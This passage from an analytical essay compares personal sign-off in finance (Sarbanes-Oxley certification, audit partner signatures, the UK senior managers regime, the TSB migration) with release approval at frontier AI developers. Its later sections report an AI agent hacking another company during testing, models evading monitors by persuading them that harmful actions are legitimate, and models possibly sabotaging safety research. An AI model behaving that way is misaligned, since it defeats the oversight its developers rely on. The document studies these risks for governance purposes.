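The threshold model can also illustrate this. The worst harm in the earlier table has H = 999 and a right threshold of 0.1 per cent. The company would go bankrupt long before paying for all of it, so it counts only 99 of the 999, which raises its own threshold to 1 per cent. A signer whose personal exposure gives her a threshold of 0.2 per cent will block some releases that the company wants. Her colleagues could fairly call her defensive, but her threshold is much closer to the right one than the company's is.

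Tetlock and Mellers discuss a related defence, in which an analyst who overestimated an enemy claims to have made "the right mistake" because underestimating it would have been far worse. A safety officer who overestimated the risk of a harmless model could say the same. If underestimating the risk really would be far worse, that justifies a strict threshold, but exaggerating the probability of harm is a poor way to apply one. An officer who reports a 5 per cent risk when she believes it is 0.5 per cent may win the argument, but colleagues who notice will discount her next warning. She can instead report 0.5 per cent and argue that even this is too high.

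The argument for defensiveness also applies only to actions that make harm less likely. Patients in the military hospitals did not measurably benefit from the treatment that doctors provided for fear of lawsuits, and very sick heart patients did worse when surgeons protected their records. A month's delay before a release helps outsiders if staff use it to repair a safeguard, but if the signer uses it to collect legal opinions, the model is still as dangerous when it is released.

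## What happened when executives and auditors had to sign?

Financial reporting in the United States became more cautious after chief executives had to certify their companies' accounts. But other reforms took effect at the same time, and some manipulation seems to have moved to areas the certification didn't cover. Findings are mixed on whether audits improved when auditors had to sign their reports or their names became public.

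These rules are the closest thing to a field test of individual sign-off. The signers were experienced people whose careers were at stake, and each rule took effect on a known date, so researchers can compare the same companies before and after it. But a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the signature from the effects of everything else that changed that year, and this limitation matters a great deal.

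### Chief executives certify the accounts

On 27 June 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices did not react when companies certified. Share prices also did not react around 15 August for the companies that had failed to certify, which is more surprising, since one would expect investors to take a missed deadline as a sign that the figures were wrong.

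Haslem's explanation, in a 2007 Florida State University article, was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". Even this result is open to dispute, because *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and found that certifying companies' shares rose more than expected on average.

Share prices are an indirect measure because they reflect whether investors learned something new, not whether executives checked the figures more carefully. The order also covered reports that companies had already filed, so the accountability came too late for executives to prepare those reports more carefully. They could only correct them or stand by them.

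About a month later Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made certification permanent. For every quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and finance chief must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material false statements, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully. Executives now know before anyone prepares the figures that they will have to certify them.

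To see whether the figures changed, researchers usually look at accruals, the gap between a company's profit and the cash it receives. Many accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Researchers use a statistical model to predict a company's normal accruals and treat the remainder, called discretionary or abnormal accruals, as a sign that managers may be adjusting profit. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found lower discretionary accruals and more conservative reporting after the Act and the SEC's certification requirement.

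Certification may not have caused any improvement that followed. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and made companies report on their internal controls, and the scandals had frightened boards and investors before executives signed the first certificates. Every large listed company had to certify, so researchers had no similar US companies without certificates to compare them with.

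Managers can also reach a profit target without changing an accounting estimate, by cancelling a research project or by producing more goods than the company needs so that each unit carries less of the factory's fixed cost. Accountants call this real earnings management. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987 until the Act and then fell significantly, while real earnings management declined before the Act and increased after it.

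A manager who cancels a project in December to reach a target can honestly certify the accounts, because they accurately report what the company did. Shareholders may lose more from the cancelled project than from an optimistic guess about bad debts.

It is uncertain how far managers switched methods. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) supported many of the earlier conclusions. But it also found that the trends depended on some research design choices, that the trade-off between the two methods had weakened after the Act, and that an attempt to replicate the original study had mixed success.

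Anyone drafting a certificate for AI models should still worry about this possibility. An officer could truthfully certify that a model scored below a danger threshold on a biology test even if the development team had spent the previous month training the model to refuse that test's questions without removing its dangerous knowledge.

### How certification passes down a company

A chief executive can't personally check the books of 40 subsidiaries, so many companies ask division heads and local finance managers to sign their own certificates, called sub-certificates. Those managers may in turn collect certificates from the people below them. A finance manager who is uneasy about a large sale may finally mention it when she has to sign for the quarter's revenue. But people can also end up collecting signatures to protect themselves.

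The value of the folder of certificates depends on how carefully the signers checked. Suppose 40 subsidiaries each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious error in their figures. Before any certificates arrive, the chance that no subsidiary has a serious error is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent.

Suppose managers find and report 80 per cent of the errors in their figures, and never report one that isn't there. A clean certificate then means that a subsidiary's figures are sound with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 99 per cent. With forty clean certificates, the probability that all the figures are sound is about 66 per cent. If managers find only half of the errors, it falls to 35 per cent. If they sign whatever they signed last quarter, it stays at 13 per cent. The chief executive receives the same forty clean certificates in all three cases.

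Subordinates' signatures may also help a top executive in court, because the criminal penalties apply only to executives who know that a report is false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of HealthSouth and the first to stand trial under the Act, after his lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden a huge fraud from him.

A frontier developer's release file depends on a similar chain. The signer relies on team leads, who rely on the engineers who ran the tests, some of whom rely on outside contractors. Asking each of them to sign helps only if it leads someone to recheck the work.

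### Auditors who sign in their own names

An outside auditor reports on whether a company's accounts are fair. One partner of the audit firm leads the work, and regulators have tried to make that person more accountable. Britain has required the partner to sign the report for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the signature requirement, and then with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. In the first year, abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold that managers like to reach. Auditors issued more qualified reports, stating reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. The results generally support the claim that signatures improved audits but made them more expensive.

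The US adopted a weaker rule after a long dispute. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator created by Sarbanes-Oxley, suggested that partners sign their reports in their own names. Audit firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations, and that fear of lawsuits would make them order unnecessary procedures. Under the eventual compromise, the partner still signs only the firm's name, but for reports issued from 31 January 2017 the firm must name the partner on a separate form, which it can file up to 35 days after the report first appears in an SEC filing.

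*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) is an early analysis comparing the first year of partner identification with the year before. Audit quality and fees increased significantly, and audits finished sooner.

In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) first made the same kind of comparison and also saw some measures improve. (Li had worked on the British study too.) They then checked whether those measures had improved more than at companies for which the rule changed little. One comparison group was large companies that had already named the partner at shareholder meetings and put a recording or transcript online. The other was companies that had received their audit reports just before the rule took effect.

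Most of the apparent improvement disappeared. Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant change attributable to the rule. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4 per cent compared with companies that had already named their partners, but not compared with the other group.

In the United States, the change in abnormal accruals relative to companies that had already named partners was not statistically significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.019 to 0.014, while Carcello and Li's corresponding estimate for Britain was −0.041. If naming partners did reduce abnormal accruals in the United States, the reduction was probably less than half as large as the British one.

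### Why the countries may differ

An obvious explanation is that a British partner signs a document that investors read, while an American partner's name goes into a database some weeks later. But a signature on the report is evidently not enough by itself. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Blay and colleagues, which found no substantial change in audit quality when partners in the Netherlands had to sign.

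American partners may also have had less room to improve, so naming them may make little difference. They already faced PCAOB inspections, personal sanctions and the threat of private lawsuits, whereas Britain does not allow the class actions that make US litigation so expensive.

The British improvement may be smaller than it first appeared, or may not exist. The rule took effect during a financial crisis, when companies and auditors had other reasons to change their behaviour. In *Real and accrual-based earnings management*, Liu (2020) found no significant change in real or accrual-based manipulation under the rule among companies that had just reached an earnings target, where manipulation is most likely. Liu could reproduce the fall in abnormal accruals with an analysis that left out other signs of manipulation.

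*The facade of accountability* (2025) compares British companies with those in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier, and reports that both kinds of manipulation increased after the British rule. Of the three analyses of this rule, one found a fall, one no change and one a rise. The results seem to depend at least as much on the choice of measures and comparison companies as on the signature.

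Experiments show more clearly how accountability affects an individual auditor. DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006), in *Accountability and auditors' materiality judgments*, asked auditors how large an error in the accounts would have to be before it mattered. Some answered anonymously, while others expected a review, had to justify their answer or expected feedback on it. Auditors under the stronger kinds of pressure treated smaller errors as important, gave more similar answers and put in more effort.

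In the earlier threshold model, these auditors applied a stricter threshold, which doesn't mean they judged more accurately. Agreement between auditors is useful to a company that wants the same evidence to lead to the same decision whoever signs, but less so if the auditors have all settled on the answer that is easiest to defend.

Accountability doesn't always make auditors stricter. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* cites an experiment by Cianci and colleagues (2017) in which naming partners led them to make judgments about write-downs that were more favourable to the client's reported value. An audit partner answers to the client who pays the fee as well as to investors, much as a safety officer answers to colleagues who want to launch a model.

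Naming one person can also make colleagues less likely to check that person's work. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market*, a theoretical paper, describes an audit firm in which partners monitor each other. When outsiders know only the firm's name, a bad audit damages every partner's reputation, so each has a reason to check the others. Naming the partner who led the audit shifts more of the damage to that person and gives the others less reason to check. The paper suggests that regulators could do more of the monitoring, or that the firm could reward partners for it.

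At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a security engineer who used to read every release file and now leaves that to the officer who signs. Even if the officer works harder than before, the company may catch fewer mistakes.

### Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

British financial regulation makes individuals responsible for parts of a company, not just for documents they sign. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks on 7 March 2016, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. Firms must also certify every year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs.

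After a failure in a manager's area, the manager is in breach only if they didn't take "reasonable steps" to make that part of the business comply with the rules. Legally this is process accountability, because a manager who took sensible precautions has a defence even if the bank's computers fail. In practice, regulators often start investigating after something has gone wrong, so outcome bias can affect their view of what was reasonable.

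The evidence that the regime works comes mostly from people working under it. In a 2020 evaluation, the PRA reported that about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The firms were answering their own regulator, and managers who believe they have become more careful may be wrong. The survey also had no comparison group of similar banks without the regime.

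Punishment has been slow. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* cites FCA figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other individuals in April 2022, six years after the regime began. An open investigation may end without a penalty, but it can still threaten someone's career for years.

The government now wants a lighter version of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR). The review began in December 2022, consultations followed in July 2025, and the first new rules came on 22 April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms*, 2026). These rules change, among other things, the requirements for statements of responsibilities and criminal record checks (FCA, *PS26/6*, 2026).

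HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) explains that the government and both regulators want to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping robust individual accountability. The rest of the reduction needs new legislation. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) predicts that this would take the certification of less senior staff, including the yearly renewal, out of primary legislation, so that regulators can design a more proportionate system. The authorities' decision to keep the named senior manager after ten years, while cutting the paperwork, reflects their confidence in the idea but does not measure its effects.

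### One paragraph at TSB

The regime's closest parallel to a frontier model release is a computer migration at TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes it in unusual detail. TSB ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, and could have stayed there until 2024. But Sabadell, the Spanish bank that bid for TSB in 2015, expected to save money by moving it to a new platform.

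Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the group of Sabadell subsidiaries that would build and run the platform. Before joining TSB he had been chief executive of the Spanish subsidiary, and he had helped to design the migration plan.

TSB first planned to move in November 2017. When the work fell behind, it postponed the move, and Abarca played an important part in that decision. TSB announced a new target, the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved the new plan, which soon slipped too. In January, the bank's risk staff warned that moving in April would mean departing from three of the principles meant to make the move safe. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had already moved and were having problems, yet nobody formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver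 the rest.

SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers and considered four critical. On 5 April 2018 it wrote to Abarca that three of the four had confirmed they were ready, and that it expected no trouble from the remaining tests. The last confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up the option of a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tests or tasks.

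A week later Abarca signed an attestation for the board. Its paragraph on SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board had a 972-page memo recommending the move, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter. Other executives had signed attestations for their own departments. All the attestations were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph.

TSB moved its data off the Lloyds computers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but online, telephone and branch banking broke down. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully fix them until December. Returning to the Lloyds computers was essentially impossible.

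The PRA found that Abarca's conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It did not accuse him of dishonesty or recklessness. It faulted him for relying on a letter that contained predictions and good intentions as well as facts, without asking for an updated letter once the tests were complete or checking whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances.

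The PRA fined him £116,600, 15 per cent of his annual income, and reduced this to £81,620 because he settled early. The bank had already paid a joint penalty of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The personal fine came almost exactly five years after the migration.

Abarca had known for two years that he answered for this project, so his accountability was pre-decisional. It may have helped lead him to support the first postponement, but it didn't lead him to challenge the letter in the final fortnight. By then he was vouching for his own plan and his former company, and the bank had publicly missed one date. The notice doesn't say that any of this influenced him, but the experiments on commitment give reason to expect bolstering under these conditions.

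A signer at an AI developer could easily receive a similar letter. In the week of a launch, an outside testing firm might write that two evaluations are still running and that it doesn't expect them to change its overall findings. The TSB case suggests that the signer should ask which tests have finished and what they found, and should not sign a statement that "they are ready" when a supplier has written only "we expect to be ready". It also suggests that the board should see the letter itself.

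The parallel is limited. A developer that hosts its own model can restore the old version, which TSB couldn't. But a bank can test whether payments work, while evaluators often disagree about what makes a model dangerous. The case also came to light because the migration failed. Other managers may have signed equally weak assurances for projects that worked and were never investigated.

### Does the act of signing make people honest?

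When the PCAOB proposed signatures in 2009, it argued that "the act of signing itself" could affect people's behaviour. Three years later, psychologists seemed to have found an easy way to increase this effect.

Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported in 2012 that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In a laboratory experiment, 37 per cent of those who signed first overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed last. In a field experiment, a car insurer's customers reported driving about 10 per cent more when they signed first, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums.

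In 2020 the same five researchers, joined by Kristal and Whillans, published six more studies that found no benefit from signing first. One repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with more than 1,200 participants. The researchers also pointed out that the two groups of insurance customers already had very different mileages before signing.

The following August, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson showed on their blog, Data Colada, that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances, but those in this file were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021.

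After the retraction, there is no good reason to expect people to fill in a release form more honestly just because the signature box is on the first page. The retraction doesn't show that signatures are useless, since people in both main groups signed and only the position of the signature differed. It also doesn't weaken the case for early accountability, because people can know the questions in advance regardless of where or when they sign.

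### The name, the penalty and the checks

The rules in finance combined three things that could each change behaviour, in different proportions.

| Rule | Made a name newly public | Added a personal penalty | Required new internal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | No, investors knew the chief executive | Yes, including prison | Yes |
| British audit signature | Yes | Uncertain | No |
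| US audit partner form | Yes | Little, if any | No |
| Senior Managers Regime | Partly | Yes, mainly fines and bans | Yes |

The US form that discloses audit partners' names comes closest to testing what publishing a name does by itself, and it had little measurable effect on average. But those partners already answered to their firms, a regulator and the courts. A safety officer might react more strongly to having her name published if nobody outside the company has ever examined her approvals.

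Naming the person responsible may matter more when that person has more to lose. Cunningham and colleagues found that abnormal accruals did fall after the US rule at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a named partner had the most to fear. Other measures of quality didn't improve consistently at those companies, so the evidence is only suggestive. None of the research separates the effect of Sarbanes-Oxley's prison terms from that of the rest of the Act. It is hard to prove what a chief executive knew, so if the prison terms mattered, it was probably because executives feared them.

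Sign-off most plausibly improves decisions by prompting extra checks, although the evidence for this is indirect. A chief executive who is worried about signing the accounts can, for example, have a finance manager in a subsidiary count the stock again. Extra checks would fit the lower discretionary accruals after Sarbanes-Oxley. They may also partly explain the higher audit fees in Britain, though partners may also be charging more for the extra risk.

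But TSB had many checks. Its executives filled in a grid of assurance questions and stored the evidence in a virtual data room, two internal departments gave opinions on the result, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. None of these checks included asking SABIS, after 5 April, for the results of the tests it had not finished by then.

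## Who signs for frontier models, and under what conditions?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve the company's risk reports, and the RSO also approves individual releases. At most other large developers, a chief executive, a group of executives or an internal council decides after hearing from safety staff. Anthropic comes closest to the conditions Lerner and Tetlock found helpful, mainly because outside experts read its reasoning in detail. But those experts have usually published their views after the decision.

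### Anthropic's two signers

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic sends the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) a draft risk report, colleagues' criticisms of it, and any outside comments that have arrived by then. The two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for releases and further development. They then share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

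Dario Amodei is the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as RSO from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. Someone in Kaplan's position understands the models very well, but he also helps direct the research whose risks he signs for.

Besides approving releases, the RSO checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the safety work has enough resources, and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules. The officer also proposes changes to those rules and decides what they mean in doubtful cases. For example, if staff disagree about whether a new internal model needs its own risk analysis, the RSO decides, and anyone who later checks whether the company followed its policy may have to start from the RSO's interpretation.

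Risk reports and releases follow different timetables. Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July, and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy describes joint approval by the chief executive and the RSO only for the periodic reports. For a launch between two reports, it has the RSO approve the decision but does not describe a comparable round of internal criticism. Anthropic did test Fable 5.1 at length before releasing it, so its practice can be more thorough than its written rules require.

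The signers also answer to colleagues. At least 200 employees receive each report without redactions, and the rest of the staff with ordinary clearance get a version with very few. Until July 2026 all of them got the full text, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive. The employees who receive the full report know the models and hold a variety of opinions, so it is hard to please them all by telling them what they want to hear. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and any complaint about the RSO must go to at least one board member.

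ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that, besides raising its misalignment rating, Anthropic quietly worsened its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It did so after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous requests. Whoever approved the previous assessment did not know about the gap, because nobody had noticed it, and signing cannot reveal a fault that nobody has looked for. But the policy also obliges Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, which gave the company a reason to admit this one.

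### The other developers

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and recommends what to do. Under the April 2025 version of the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee in 2025. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework assigns legal compliance to corporate entities.

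Sam Altman, the chief executive, is therefore the signer at OpenAI unless he delegates the decision. If he does, outsiders may never learn who signed. OpenAI named nobody for the GPT-4o update, for example.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of a model known as Astra after tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The model had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the 2025 framework requires safeguards even before release. In July, an AI agent under test had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 18 August, X-Risk Daily reports, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also delayed a release that week, citing a safety review.

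These decisions were costly, and in the first, the framework seems to have worked as written. The second followed a public embarrassment, when almost any signer would have had a personal reason to be cautious. It is also impossible to tell from a pause alone whether the advisory group persuaded a reluctant chief executive or he had already decided.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. In the February 2025 version of its framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council approved the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. X-Risk Daily reports that Demis Hassabis, who had led the company since its founding, stepped back from day-to-day control in August 2026. This need not change which council approves a model, but it may change whose opinion the members worry about.

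Microsoft's February 2025 framework gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Staff had to send them a written recommendation arguing, among other things, that the model's benefits outweighed its remaining risk. Meta's framework, from the same month, let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

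xAI took a different approach in its draft of February 2025, which proposed an owner for each major risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A risk owner answers for one danger across all the company's models, whereas a signer answers for one decision about one model. The owner of the biological risk might spend a year improving the filters and still have no say on launch day.

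These four documents date from 2025, and developers revise such documents often, so the details may since have changed.

In a December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the French non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The governance criteria included whether a company names an owner for every key risk and has a set procedure for deciding whether to go ahead. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

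The graders assessed what companies had written down. A developer would score well for an excellent document it ignored and badly for a vague one, even if its safety officer was fearless. The scores are therefore better evidence of how firmly an outsider could hold a signer to a promise than of how well the signer makes decisions.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Several frameworks let a signer take other companies' behaviour into account. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

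Anthropic's current policy contains three conditional promises. Two concern "highly capable" models, the company's term for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
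| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying |

Both promises to delay depend on good evidence about rivals. Suppose Anthropic has two close competitors and knows little about their unreleased models or safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and cannot show that both competitors are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but the officer who wants to pause would then have to persuade the company, whereas under the old policy she could have pointed to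 a missing safeguard.

The board and the Trust must also approve a risk report when the decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk, the idea that a company's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This rule brings in more people when the argument for release is most convenient. Such a report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public.

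It also gives the signers a reason to avoid that argument. They can approve the report themselves if they judge that their model's absolute risk is low, but they need the agreement of two more bodies if they admit that the risk is high and defend it by comparison with a rival's. The policy does not specify who decides when the comparison plays a "major role", and the RSO makes the judgment calls on interpretation. The board and the Trust see every approved report and could object, but only after the signers have made their decision.

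OpenAI's 2025 framework handled the same problem differently, by allowing the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. Outsiders can check whether a rival has released a system more easily than they can check Anthropic's beliefs about who is ahead, so a signer at OpenAI would find it harder than one at Anthropic to relax the requirements on a hunch.

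The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied that the changes to the company's policy were necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and discusses his reply. Flexibility has some merit because people may follow an approved method even when it is defective, as Patil and colleagues warned. But a fixed rule protects an officer who wants to say no, and gives a reviewer something definite to check.

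### What outside experts could see, and when

Anthropic requires outside reviewers to understand how a test of a model can mislead, and to have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationship with anyone there. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with AI developers. Since April 2026, the Trust has approved the choice of reviewers and has been able to request a review itself (Anthropic, 2026).

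The rules are weaker about when a review has to happen. Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether the model is that capable.

The reviewers publish their comments after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. If the two signers approve a report on 1 August and pass it on the same day, the reviewers may receive it on 8 August and publish on 7 September. Anthropic usually also asks some trusted outsiders to comment on the draft. It hopes eventually to complete the full review before the board's review, but even then the signers might already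 have approved the report.

A review that comes after the release decision can still improve that decision, because the signers know beforehand that experts will read the report. But the experts may know something the signers don't, and by then they can't use it to inform the decision.

METR has been Anthropic's most regular outside reviewer. In a 2025 pilot, it received drafts of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it published reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version (METR, 2026).

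METR's review in May was more critical. It examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed, because evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields.

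METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report again, so informed readers have apparently led the company to correct its published reasoning. But by then customers had been using Opus 4.6 since February, and correcting the report could not change the decision to release it.

### The October 2026 review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026, is the review that bears most directly on sign-off. It assessed Anthropic's argument that its own models' misbehaviour was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers relied only on the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing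 the company's comments and did not change its conclusions.

METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause more harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. It also doubted that the risk report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

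One of METR's criticisms concerned a test of how well models can act covertly, which Anthropic had used to estimate whether a model could evade monitoring inside the company. METR pointed out that the test missed some methods, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and that models had since used such methods in real incidents. Some incidents also resembled a kind of hidden misbehaviour that the report had called unlikely, which cast doubt on that part of the argument.

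A signer should care why the risk is low. Good safeguards may also contain next month's model, but if the risk is low because current models lack the ability to do serious harm, a more capable model removes that reason for confidence. METR's reading would have helped the signers ask, before the next release, whether the argument still held for a more capable model. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 seven weeks before the review appeared. The company does seem to have asked something similar on its own, since it reassessed the risk of misbehaviour for that release, and under its policy an early case for safety may rely heavily on a model's limits.

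METR also saw the private report, which gave examples of worrying behaviour by models and showed how the monitoring had responded. These led METR to judge that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than readers of the public version would suppose. A critic who reads only that version may therefore ask a signer the wrong questions.

METR advised Anthropic to publish four of the redacted passages, to have a team try to defeat the monitoring system from end to end, and to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI might corrupt the company's own decisions about safety. The last recommendation directly concerns the signers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. If a model helps check the case for its own safety, the people who approve that case need a way to catch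 its mistakes, a problem the flight simulator experiments on automation bias made clear. It is not yet clear whether Anthropic has followed METR's advice.

### More access, and more redactions

On 5 November, METR published a further assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the company had given the public a more reassuring impression.

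*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

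The public sentence may have been an honest summary of a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty that a reader would have needed to know about to question the people who approved it. Anthropic's signers approve both the argument and its public version, so someone outside the company has to compare the two.

Only a few people can make that comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its broad conclusions freely and describe much of what it had to leave out, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

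On 15 October, 春夏冬 reports, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, under which six METR employees would get office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged advice, and they normally cannot see the models' internal design. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can demand the removal of certain categories of information and makes the final decision on what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly how much access it had. The October review came five days later, so it can't have prompted the announcement.

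An embedded team could solve the timing problem if its members saw the file before the signers did, but the announced terms don't require the signers to wait for the team.

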